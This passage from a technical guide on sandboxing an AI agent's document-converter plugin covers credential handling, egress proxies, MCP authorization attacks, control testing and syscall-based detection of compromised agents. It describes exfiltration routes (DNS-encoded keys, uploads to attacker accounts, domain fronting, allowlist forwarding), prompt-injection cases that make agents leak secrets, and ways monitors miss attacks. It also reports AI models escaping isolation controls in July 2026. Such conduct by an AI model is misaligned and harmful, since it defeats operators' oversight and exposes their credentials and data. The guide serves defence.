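| Put it in the answer to the agent | `write` | The converter may write to its standard output |
| Put it in a name lookup | `socket`, `sendto` | The converter may query the name server |
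| Upload it to the recognition service | `socket`, `connect`, `write` | The converter may send data to that host |

Any one of the last four steps is enough. For the name lookup, the code looks up a name like `k7f3q9.attacker.example`, whose first part contains a piece of the key, and an ordinary name server passes the query to the attacker's server. For the upload, the code signs in to the recognition service with a key from the attacker's account and sends a picture of the operator's key. The attacker then finds the text in their account's results.

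In practice, credentials can also leak through the plugin's answer to the agent. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of test attacks on AI agents by the company's security team. Even when network restrictions prevented direct theft, the team could often get credentials through the chat window. It gave the agent a series of reasonable-looking tasks that failed, until the agent printed its secrets to explain the errors. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many revealed a secret.

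### Where credentials get into a sandbox

A sandbox can contain credentials that its operator never meant to put there. NVIDIA's team found tokens in environment variables, Git repositories, `.env` files, shell histories and `.netrc` files, where some programs store passwords. These are the main routes into a plugin's sandbox and the control for each:

| Route | What a plugin could get | Control |
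|---|---|---|
| Inherited environment variables | Cloud passwords and keys for other services | Start the plugin with an empty environment and add only the variables it needs |
| Files in the home directory | Login keys, Git passwords, cloud and Kubernetes credentials | Mount only the working directories |
| Open descriptors | Files and connections that the launcher had open | Close every descriptor the plugin doesn't need before loading it |
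| Agent sockets | The use of login keys that another program holds | Don't mount the socket, and block local sockets |
| Cloud metadata address | Temporary credentials for the whole virtual machine | Block the address, and give the machine few rights |
| Leftovers from earlier tasks | Cached tokens and downloaded files | Replace the sandbox regularly |

When a program calls `execve`, it supplies the new program's environment as a list. The launcher can pass the converter a list with two or three entries, and the converter can pass the extractor an empty one. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends starting sandboxes in general with few or no credentials, then adding what the current task needs.

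A read-only mount doesn't protect credentials, because a thief only needs to read them. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists files to leave out or clean before mounting a code directory, including `.env`, `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.docker/config.json`, `~/.kube/config`, and any file ending in `.pem` or `.key`. The converter's rules let it read any such file stored in `/work/in`.

An SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents) is a small program that holds a user's login keys and signs login requests for any program that can connect to its socket. It never reveals the keys, but a plugin with access to the socket can log in to the user's servers for as long as that access lasts. The converter's seccomp profile blocks local sockets, and the SSH agent's socket isn't present in its container.

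On the large cloud platforms, a program can request credentials for its virtual machine from the address `169.254.169.254`, which exists only inside that machine's network. The request uses HTTP on port 80, and the converter's Landlock rules block the request because they allow TCP connections only to ports 443 and 53. If a plugin needs port 80 to download web pages, its operator has to block the address in a firewall or proxy instead.

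The MCP client needs the same protection. According to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, a malicious remote server can answer a client's first request with a supposed link to its login information that actually points to the metadata address. A client that follows the link may fetch the machine's credentials and leak part of the response in an error report. The guidance recommends blocking the whole range `169.254.0.0/16`. Ideally, a proxy should do this, because home-made checks often miss addresses written in octal or hexadecimal.

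### Four ways to supply the converter's key

The converter needs some way to pay for text recognition. The four arrangements differ in what an attacker who controls the converter can do afterwards:

| Arrangement | Can the converter copy the credential? | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Key in an environment variable | Yes, without a system call | Use the key from any computer, for everything it permits, until the operator revokes it |
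| Key in a mounted file | Yes, by reading the file | The same |
| Short-lived token of narrow scope | Yes | Use the token from any computer, for its limited purpose, until it expires |
| Key added by an egress proxy | No | Make any request the proxy accepts, while in control of the converter |

Local servers usually get credentials from environment variables. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) tells implementations that communicate over standard input and output to do this. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) adds that the protocol doesn't specify how a server should authenticate itself to the services behind it. NVIDIA considers environment variables reasonable when only the operator's own code runs in a container, but insecure when an agent can run arbitrary commands there. The converter falls between these cases because it has a fixed task, but its extractor parses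 documents from strangers.

A key in a mounted file is easier to restrict than one in an environment variable. Landlock rules can let the converter read `/run/secrets/ocr-key` while denying the extractor access, so an attacker who takes over only the extractor can't open the key. If the converter reads the file on each call, the operator can also replace the key without restarting the container. Neither measure helps when the attacker controls the converter itself. Splitting the converter into stages, as Sandlock allows, would keep the key away from the code that reads documents.

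A trusted process outside the sandbox, often called a token broker, keeps the long-term key. For each tool call, it requests a token from the recognition service that permits only text recognition and expires after, say, five minutes, provided the service offers such tokens. A stolen token then works for at most five minutes, whereas an ordinary key that is replaced every 90 days and stolen at a random moment works for another 45 days on average. NVIDIA also recommends revoking the token as soon as the task is complete, which would shorten the period further for a ten-second conversion.

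The broker must not issue a token to every process that requests one. If a compromised converter can request a new token every five minutes, the expiry time makes little difference. The launcher should request one token per tool call and pass it to the converter, so that the converter has no connection to the broker.

All the converter's network requests must go through an egress proxy, a trusted process outside the sandbox. The converter sends a request without a key, and the proxy checks it, adds the key and forwards it over HTTPS. Anthropic recommends this pattern because the sandboxed program never receives the credential, and the operator can store keys, restrict destinations and record requests in one place.

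NVIDIA's advice became stricter during 2026. In January, its security team classed network restrictions as mandatory but only recommended secret injection, which keeps credentials such as environment variables from being shared with the agent. In July, it advised operators never to give an agent access to persistent secrets. The proxy is the best of the four arrangements for the converter, because the recognition service accepts ordinary web requests and the author can change where the converter sends them.

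### One request through the egress proxy

Anthropic describes a container that has no outside network and reaches the proxy through a local socket mounted from the host. Docker's `--network none` option removes the network. A microVM can similarly reach the proxy through a virtual socket to the host.

The converter can use this design without gaining the right to open local sockets. When a tool call arrives, the launcher connects to the proxy's socket and passes the open connection to the converter as descriptor 3. It then installs a second seccomp filter that refuses `socket` and `connect`, and loads the converter. The container's profile has to let the launcher open local sockets, but the second filter removes that right before any untrusted code runs. The converter reads from and writes to descriptor 3 and can't open any other connection. It no longer needs name lookups, which closes that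 route for stealing data. It should mark descriptor 3 to close when the extractor loads.

A request for one page then takes this route:

1. The converter writes an unencrypted HTTP request to descriptor 3, with the page image and the language code.
2. The proxy compares the request with its rules and rejects it if anything differs.
3. The proxy removes any credential the converter included and adds the operator's API key.
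4. The proxy looks up `ocr.example.com`, checks the host's certificate and sends the request over HTTPS.
5. The proxy returns the recognized text to the converter through the same connection.

In step 3, removing the existing credential matters as much as adding the new one. Otherwise, malicious code could include a key for the attacker's account and upload the lease to that account. The proxy would forward the request because the destination is correct.

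The proxy's rules could be:

| Part of the request | Rule |
|---|---|
| Method and path | Only `POST /v1/recognize` |
| Body | One image of at most 10 MB and a permitted language code |
| Number of requests | At most 60 per tool call |
| Redirects | Not followed |

Under these rules, a compromised converter can't copy the key, but it can still use the service. It could send 60 arbitrary pictures per call, which would waste at most 60 cents at one cent per page. It could also submit the wrong pages or falsify the text that comes back.

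The damage would be greater if the proxy accepted every path on the host. Many services let customers list earlier jobs, so the converter could read every document the operator had submitted. Some also have a diagnostic page that returns the headers of each request. A converter that requested this page through the proxy would receive the API key.

The proxy has to read data from a hostile program, so a flaw in it could expose the key. The proxy should be small, run under its own user account and never write the key to its logs. Checks on tool arguments remain useful because the proxy receives page images and can't determine which document the user wanted to convert.

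### What inspecting HTTPS requires

The proxy in this design can read the converter's requests because the converter sends them unencrypted over a private connection. Most existing programs encrypt their own requests. When such a program uses an ordinary proxy, it has the proxy open a tunnel to a named host, then sends encrypted data through it. The proxy can allow or refuse the host, but it can't check the path or add a key.

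To do either, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. According to Anthropic, this requires three things:

1. The proxy runs outside the sandbox.
2. The plugin trusts a certificate authority that belongs to the proxy. The proxy can then present its own certificate for `ocr.example.com`, and the plugin accepts it.
3. The plugin's traffic reaches the proxy, usually because the variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY` name its address.

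The proxy decrypts each request, checks or changes it, and encrypts it again for the real service, so it can read everything the plugin sends, including passwords and private documents. The private key of its certificate authority also needs protection, because anyone who stole it could impersonate any website to programs that trust that authority.

Some programs ignore the proxy variables. The `fetch` function in Node.js ignores them by default, although version 24 and later have a setting that makes it use them. A firewall rule can redirect these programs' connections to the proxy without any change to the programs. Programs that accept only one particular certificate will still fail to connect.

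A rule about host names is weaker when traffic isn't decrypted. Anthropic's sandbox runtime doesn't decrypt traffic by default and relies on the host name that the client supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might get around the rule by domain fronting, which means naming a permitted host in the visible part of the connection and a different one inside the encrypted request. This works when a shared delivery network serves both hosts and forwards the request according to the encrypted name.

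### An allowlist includes the reach of every service on it

A permitted host can pass data on to other hosts. Suppose the recognition service accepts image URLs as well as images, and downloads the image from any URL it receives. A converter that can contact only `ocr.example.com` could send it the URL `https://attacker.example/k7f3q9.png`, with part of a stolen text encoded in the file name. The service would then request that file from the attacker's server, and the attacker could read the file name in the server's log.

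Let *A* be the hosts on the allowlist, and let *F(h)* be the hosts to which *h* will pass data at a client's request. The plugin can then send data to at least

*R* = *A* ∪ ⋃ *F(h)*, for all *h* in *A*

If one of those hosts also forwards data, the set of reachable hosts grows again. A plugin whose allowlist has a single host can therefore reach the whole internet if that host fetches arbitrary addresses.

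A thief can use a service to steal data even if the service never contacts anyone else, because code repositories, file storage and e-mail services let any customer store data for later collection. An operator who lets a plugin contact such a service also lets it reach every account there, unless a proxy controls which account the plugin uses. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any permitted domain, and advises operators to check whether the agent's credentials for a permitted domain could trigger further network requests.

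The remedy is to allow specific operations instead of whole hosts. The converter's proxy accepts only one HTTP method on one path, and the body must be an image, so the converter can't submit a web address. For a code repository, a proxy might permit downloads from two named projects and refuse every upload. These rules take more work to write than a list of host names, and somebody has to update them when the service changes.

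Restrictions on network access can also fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that is tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. It doesn't need to have an ordinary bug, because it is allowed to perform every operation involved. The egress proxy becomes one if it adds the operator's key to a request the operator would never have made. The converter becomes one when an injected instruction leads the agent to request the salary list.

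The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes a case that involves OAuth, a standard with which a user lets an application act for them at another service without giving it their password. The user approves the application on a consent page, and the application receives a token, a string that proves the approval. Suppose a remote MCP server gives its clients access to a file storage service. The server has a single identity at the storage service, whichever client it is working for. The attack runs as follows:

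1. The user connects normally and approves the MCP server on the storage service's consent page. The storage service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the MCP server and gives an address of their own for the reply.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a login for this new client.
4. The user clicks the link. The storage service finds its cookie and skips the consent page, because it recognizes the MCP server's identity.
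5. The MCP server completes the login and sends an authorization code to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses it to reach the user's files through the MCP server.

The attack works only if the MCP server lets new clients register automatically and doesn't ask the user about each one. The guidance therefore requires the server to show its own consent page for every new client before contacting the storage service. The page must name the client and the address that will receive the reply. The server must also reject any reply address that doesn't exactly match the one the client registered.

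A sandbox around the MCP server wouldn't prevent this attack, because the server makes its usual system calls, contacts its usual hosts and uses its own valid identity.

### Which tokens an MCP server may accept

The protocol's authorization rules are optional and apply to servers that clients reach over HTTP. They would matter for the converter if its author offered it as a remote service at `https://convert.example.com/mcp`. A client would then send an access token with every request, and the converter would have to check the token before accepting it.

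Each token has an audience, the service it was issued for. The client names the converter's address in a `resource` parameter when it requests the token, and the converter must reject any token issued for another service. If a malicious calendar server copies a user's calendar token, the converter will refuse it, but the thief can still use it at the calendar service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that the `resource` parameter binds a token to its audience only when the authorization server, which issues the tokens, supports this.

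The rules also forbid token passthrough, in which a server forwards a client's token to another service. The converter would need a separate token for `ocr.example.com`. If it forwarded the user's token instead, the recognition service might log the request as coming from someone other than the converter, and its per-customer limits might fail. Someone with a stolen token could then take data from the recognition service through the converter.

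A token's scopes list what its holder may do. Under the guidance, servers should start with a small scope and ask for more when an operation needs it. When a client's token isn't sufficient, the server replies with an error that names the missing scope, and the client can ask the user to approve it. But if the server's initial reply names no scope, the client requests every scope the server advertises, so a server that advertises all its scopes tends to receive tokens with far more rights than one conversion needs.

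The July 2026 version of the protocol tightened these rules. If a reply names an authorization server, the client must now check which server sent it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, client credentials also stay bound to the authorization server that issued them.

These rules limit where a token works and what it permits, but the plugin still receives the token. A compromised remote converter could use each user's token at the converter's own address until the token expired, so the specification recommends short lifetimes here too.

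### Withdrawing rights when a subtask ends

An expiry time is a guess about how long a plugin will need a right. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) instead studies withdrawing the right when the work that justified it is finished. Its system, PORTICO, sits between a coding agent's language model and its tools. A contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, and which events end each temporary right.

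In PORTICO's main example, an agent has to change a file called `src/api.py` and, for part of the work, a second file. When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO gives it a handle, a reference that works only for that file and only during that part of the task. PORTICO invalidates the handle when the tests pass. The model may still have the file's name in its context, but a call that uses the old handle fails. The model can't extend its access by reporting that the work is unfinished, because PORTICO relies only on trusted events, such as a test result or a person's approval.

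Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same rights at the same moments but never withdrew them. Most of the tests used the model Qwen3-Coder 30B:

| Test | PORTICO | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Late attempts to read a file again that succeeded | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, rights never withdrawn |
| Late writes with an old handle, scripted test | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6, rights never withdrawn |
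| Late file, Git and network operations by a model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6, rights never withdrawn |
| Ordinary coding tasks completed | 161 of 185 | 180 of 185, fixed allowlist |

The differences in the first three rows follow almost directly from the design, since a system that never withdraws a right will allow it to be used late. They show that PORTICO works as intended in a small number of cases, but not how often an agent misuses old rights in practice.

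The last row shows that PORTICO completed fewer tasks than a fixed allowlist, 87% compared with 97%. Santos-Grueiro attributes the failures to rights that were too narrow, requests the contract didn't offer, excessive caution around hostile text, and mistakes by the model. A version that didn't let the agent request rights beyond its initial ones completed only 21%, so requests let the agent complete most of the tasks it would otherwise have failed. In a further set of 42 runs, PORTICO completed 31, while the version that never withdrew rights completed all 42.

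Santos-Grueiro also tested a version that showed the model every operation but still checked each handle before acting. It blocked the same six late operations, so the check provides the protection. Hiding unavailable operations from the model had no consistent effect on how often it attempted forbidden ones. PORTICO blocked 67 attempts in one set of tests, compared with 84 when everything was visible, and 48 in another set, compared with 39.

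PORTICO depends on a correct contract and on every operation passing through it. It can withdraw a handle because the handle works only within PORTICO. But an API key that the converter has copied keeps working after PORTICO closes the task, and only the service that issued the key can cancel it.

The egress proxy can also limit use of the converter's key to the duration of a tool call. The launcher opens a new connection to the proxy for each call and closes it from the proxy's side when the call ends or its time limit passes. Malicious code that survives in the converter's process can then no longer reach the proxy through descriptor 3, and the second filter prevents it from opening another connection.

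## Testing the sandbox and reading its alarms

The converter now runs under a seccomp profile, a second filter from its launcher, Landlock rules, the container's settings and an egress proxy. A misspelled option can switch one of these off without affecting ordinary conversions, so the operator has to test each control separately.

### Checking that the controls are active

The kernel reports a running process's restrictions in `/proc/<pid>/status`, where `<pid>` is the process's number. For the converter, the file should include these lines:

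```
Uid:              10001  10001  10001  10001
CapPrm:           0000000000000000
CapEff:           0000000000000000
CapBnd:           0000000000000000
NoNewPrivs:       1
Seccomp:          2
Seccomp_filters:  2
```

According to the Linux manual's *proc_pid_status(5)*, `Seccomp` is 0 without seccomp, 1 in strict mode and 2 with a filter. `Seccomp_filters` counts the filters, here the container's profile and the one the launcher adds. The extractor should show 3 if it installs its own final filter. The zeros in the capability lines mean the converter has none of the administrator's rights.

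The operator should read this file from another process. Cook's kernel patch */proc/pid/status* explains that if a process is made to query its own seccomp state, the filter can kill it or make the query return zero, as if seccomp were off.

A value of 2 doesn't show which filter is loaded. If the operator leaves `seccomp=converter.json` out of the Docker command, Docker applies its default profile and the file looks the same. The launcher can detect this by calling `madvise` with a length of zero, which has no effect. Docker's default profile allows `madvise` and the converter's profile doesn't, so the launcher should refuse to load the converter if the call succeeds.

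The status file has no line for Landlock, so the operator has to attempt a forbidden action to find out whether Landlock's rules apply. `docker inspect` prints the mounts, limits and network mode that Docker recorded for the container, and the operator can compare them with the intended settings. Under gVisor or a microVM, the host's `/proc` describes the Sentry or the virtual machine monitor, so the operator has to read the converter's status file inside the sandbox.

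### Testing each permission

Each line of the permission statement needs a test of something it permits and a test of something it forbids, as in Wang and Zheng's ten checks of Sandlock. The tester can build a copy of the image with a small test program in place of the converter, so that the launcher starts the test program under the converter's rules.

| Permission | Should succeed | Should fail | Control that refuses it |
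|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the named document | Read the lease through the descriptor from the launcher | Open `/work/in/salaries.pdf` by name | Landlock |
| 2. Start only the extractor | Start `/opt/convert/extract` | Start `/bin/sh` | Landlock |
| 3. Use only the recognition service | Send a page image through descriptor 3 | Open a new socket; ask the proxy for a list of earlier jobs | Seccomp; egress proxy |
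| 4. Create one text file | Create `/work/out/lease.txt` | Open an existing text file for writing | Seccomp |
| 5. Use the standard streams | Answer a tool call on standard output | Write to a log file that the launcher had open | The launcher, which closed the descriptor |

The tester should repeat the forbidden actions from inside the extractor, which has fewer rights, and call `mount` to check that the kernel kills the process.

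A forbidden action can fail for reasons other than the sandbox. Trying to read a login key doesn't test Landlock if the container has no login key, because the kernel reports that the file doesn't exist. The tester should create a decoy file that ordinary permissions allow the program to read, then run the test once without Landlock. If the read fails even then, the test can't detect a missing rule. Likewise, the test image needs a real `/bin/sh` so that an attempt to start a shell doesn't fail because the shell is missing.

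A test that creates two files in `/work/out` will succeed, because no control enforces the limit of one file per call. The tester should keep this test and record the result as a known gap.

The permission statement doesn't cover every kind of harm. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a test kit for code written by agents, also considers programs that exhaust the host's resources or keep running after their job ends. To test for these in the converter's sandbox, the tester can request more than 512 MB of memory, start more than 32 processes and leave a child process running when the tool call ends.

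ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* can help find missing rules. It runs inside a sandbox and reports which resources it can reach, including local sockets. Its fast mode skips some directories and may miss sockets there. The converter's profile doesn't let a program list directories, so the tester would have to run the probe under a looser filter. The probe would then test the container's mounts and network, but not the converter's full restrictions.

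### Removing a control on purpose

The tester can check that the converter fails closed by removing one required control at a time:

| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Rename `converter.json` | Docker reports an error and starts no container |
| Leave the seccomp option out of the Docker command | The launcher's `madvise` call succeeds, so the launcher exits |
| Start the machine with Landlock disabled | The launcher exits before loading the converter |
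| Stop the egress proxy | The tool call fails, and no request leaves by another route |

In each case, the tester should also confirm that no text file appeared in `/work/out`, because a launcher can print an error message and still continue.

### Repeating the tests after updates

The operator should repeat all these tests after every update to the kernel, the container software, a library or the plugin, and store the results with the version numbers.

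Moving software to another machine can also change which system calls it makes. Programs usually read the time through the vDSO, kernel code that runs inside the process without a system call. On a machine whose clock doesn't support this, the library function has to make the `clock_gettime` system call instead, which the converter's profile doesn't allow. The Linux kernel documentation recommends checking for such cases on x86 by testing with a clock source such as `acpi_pm`.

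If every test passes, the stated rules held for the actions tested, on that machine and with those versions. The kernel may still contain flaws that the tests miss. For example, a test using an ordinary `connect` would probably have passed while Landlock had the TCP bug that developers fixed in July 2026. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* excludes kernel exploits from its threat model. Anthropic has put more effort into containment than into any other part of its agent security, and reports that many of its most surprising security failures occurred there.

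### What a refused call can mean

When the kernel refuses one of the converter's system calls, the cause may be harmless:

| Cause | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed library | A new version writes output with `writev` instead of `write` | The refusals start with the update and affect every run |
| Rare legitimate path | The converter calls `clock_gettime` on a machine with a different clock | The refusal returns when the tester recreates the conditions |
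| Bug | A retry tries to write to the finished text file again | The source code contains the mistake |
| Attack | A malformed PDF makes the extractor call `socket` | The extractor's own code never uses that call |

The operator can run the document again in a disposable sandbox that has no connection to the proxy. A second refusal doesn't rule out an attack, since a malicious PDF may cause one every time.

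The kernel might not log a refusal. Its `actions_logged` setting determines which seccomp actions can appear in the log, and it can't include allowed calls. According to *seccomp(2)*, a filter that returns an error must normally request logging with the flag `SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_LOG`. The converter's profile doesn't set this flag, so its author should add it if the container software supports it.

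A kernel log entry identifies a process, but not the tool call that started it. So the launcher should record each tool call's identifier, its start and end times, the IDs of the processes it started, a hash of the document, and the versions of the profile, image and kernel. A process has a different ID inside a container than on the host, and the `NSpid` line of its status file lists both when the operator reads it on the host. The operator should keep these records outside the sandbox and leave the document's text and the API key out of them.

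Matching events to calls is easiest when each call or session has its own sandbox. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave every agent session its own container and tracer. They checked 30 sessions, run three at a time, and found none of the 8,240 recorded events in another session's log.

### Why most alarms can be false

Take a hypothetical service that runs the converter 20,000 times a day. An attacker compromises 2 of those runs. A detector flags 90% of compromised runs and 0.5% of harmless ones:

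| Runs | Number per day | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 2 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |
| Harmless | 19,998 | 19,998 × 0.005 ≈ 100 |

The share of alarms that are real is

1.8 / (1.8 + 100) ≈ 1.8%

If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, investigating them all takes 17 hours of work a day and finds fewer than two compromised runs. Perfect detection would raise the share of real alarms only to about 2%, because harmless runs are so much more common. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.05% would raise that share to about 15%.

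If the detector stopped every run it flagged, it would end about 100 good conversions a day. That would be worthwhile only if a compromised run did at least 56 times as much harm as a failed conversion, assuming the detector acted before the harm was done. If the benefit is less certain, it is better to alert a person or hold the result until someone has checked it.

An exact rule can block calls immediately. The extractor has no legitimate reason to open a socket, so a filter that refuses the call should cause very few false alarms. If a later version needs a socket, the conversion fails with a clear cause, and the author can correct the profile.

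*MalTool* (2026) reports a similar problem with scanners that look for malicious code in agent tools. Two of the researchers examined 200 randomly chosen tools that one scanner had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour. In the same study, VirusTotal raised no false alarms but missed most of the malicious tools.

### Detecting abnormal system calls

A detector can also look for unusual behaviour among permitted calls. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Stephanie Forrest and colleagues recorded short sequences of system calls from a program's normal runs and treated unfamiliar sequences as a possible sign of intrusion.

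STIDE, a detector of this kind, slides a window along the list of calls and looks up each sequence in its record. With a window of six calls, a run of 10,000 calls contains 9,995 sequences. If each sequence in a harmless run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being new, independently of the others, a detector that raises an alarm at the first new sequence has a 1 − 0.99999^9,995, or about 9.5%, chance of flagging the run. Such a detector can therefore flag many harmless runs even if new sequences are very rare.

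*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested STIDE and other detectors on 60 ordinary runs and 55 attacks that change an agent's memory, instructions or settings. Broad detectors flagged a substantial share of the ordinary activity, and more selective ones covered only some of the attacks. A malicious memory update can involve exactly the same file operation as a legitimate one. The converter has the same problem when an injected request makes it convert the salary list instead of the lease.

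King and colleagues recorded 4,047 agent sessions with `strace`, about a third of which contained an attack that took effect. Four of their ten main detectors used numerical features, such as counts and rates of different calls, and the other six were language models that read a text summary of the evidence. Models of the raw call sequence did worse. They measured each detector by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random malicious session a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for kinds of attack that were absent from the training data, using system calls alone:

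| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Falco, a monitoring program, with its default rules | 0.572 |
| Two conventional machine learning models | 0.733 and 0.750 |
| Three general language models | 0.725 to 0.775 |
| The best language model trained for the task | 0.922 |

System calls were most useful when the attack left no trace in the agent's conversation. When training had included the same kind of attack, detectors using system calls averaged 0.976 on tools that silently copied credentials into a log, compared with 0.586 for detectors using only the conversation and tool descriptions. For attacks that only manipulated the retrieved text, the scores were 0.703 with system calls and 0.906 with the conversation. Detectors that used both generally worked best.

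The number of false alarms an operator would get depends on the score at which the detector raises an alarm, which an AUROC of 0.922 doesn't specify. Detectors can also learn accidental features of the test environment. The AUROC of one of King and colleagues' models fell to 0.662 when they changed the agent software, mainly because the original software always wrote files in `/tmp` and the replacement often didn't.

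### Tracing agents with eBPF

`strace` runs beside the program it watches, and a hostile program might interfere with it. Extended BPF, or eBPF, lets an administrator attach small programs to events in the host's kernel, outside the converter's container. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use it to connect what a language model tells an agent to do with what the agent's processes then do:

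1. One eBPF program attaches to the encryption library and copies the agent's messages to and from the model before encryption or after decryption.
2. Another follows new processes and records selected system calls, including `openat2`, `connect` and `execve`. It discards events from processes that the agent didn't start.
3. AgentSight links a model's response to later events by their timing, usually within 100 to 500 milliseconds, by the family tree of processes, and by matching file names or commands.
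4. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

Zheng and colleagues ran three programming tasks three times each, with and without AgentSight. The tasks took 0.4% to 4.9% longer with it, and 2.9% longer on average.

Zheng and colleagues report one test of AgentSight against prompt injection, in which a hidden instruction on a web page made an agent send the system's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack with high confidence. They don't give a false alarm rate, so an operator can't estimate how many of AgentSight's alarms would be real. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, which could mislead it too.

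This kind of tracing might miss the converter. Docker's background service starts the container, so the converter isn't a descendant of the agent's process. AgentSight would probably discard the converter's events unless the operator also configured it to follow the container.

More recent systems use similar evidence for other purposes. *Agent-Warden* (2026) uses eBPF to track which processes have handled which files. *ActPlane* (2026) can do more than raise an alarm because, according to King and colleagues, it enforces rules about where information may flow.

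### Grading sandboxes on a common scale

In March 2026, georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposed a common scale for comparing agent sandboxes. It has seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. The scoring rules in the *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* grade the strength of each layer from 0 to 4:

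| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No restriction | Full network access |
| 1 | The program can bypass the restriction | Proxy variables that a program may ignore |
| 2 | Separate software enforces the restriction, and the operator can change it | A proxy to which a firewall redirects all traffic |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the restriction, and nobody can undo it during the session | Seccomp or Landlock |
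| 4 | Hardware enforces the restriction, or the resource is absent | No network device; a key that stays outside the sandbox |

A separate score from 0 to 3 measures how detailed the control is. georgebuilds gives the sandbox service E2B a strength of 4 for separation from the host but only 1 for credentials, because an agent can read secrets from environment variables.

By these rules, the converter would score 3 for files and 4 for both network and credentials. The taxonomy counts data theft as "addressed" if all three scores are at least 2. But an injected instruction could still make the agent convert the salary list and paste the text into a public reply.

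The strength scores depend more on the type of mechanism than on the rules the operator gives it. A seccomp filter can score 3 whether it allows 46 system calls or 300. The scoring criteria are also inconsistent about containers. One gives containers with seccomp a 3, but another requires evidence of gVisor, a virtual machine or something equivalent for any score above 2. The taxonomy grades a combination of products by taking the highest score in each layer. This assumes the products work together, but Landlock, for example, may not work under gVisor.

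Most of the published scores are based on documentation. The project also offers `ast-probe`, which tests a sandbox from inside. It can't detect logging outside the sandbox, can misidentify some virtual machines as ordinary processes, and can't grade credential protection if it finds no credentials.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, points out two further omissions. The taxonomy has no score for the response after a sandbox fails, such as replacing stolen credentials or shutting down the agent. Its logging score doesn't measure how quickly an alarm reaches a person. The writer tried to grade the OpenAI test environment from which models escaped in July 2026, but public reports left out too much. They described its separation from the host only as "highly isolated" and didn't mention its resource limits or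 file restrictions.
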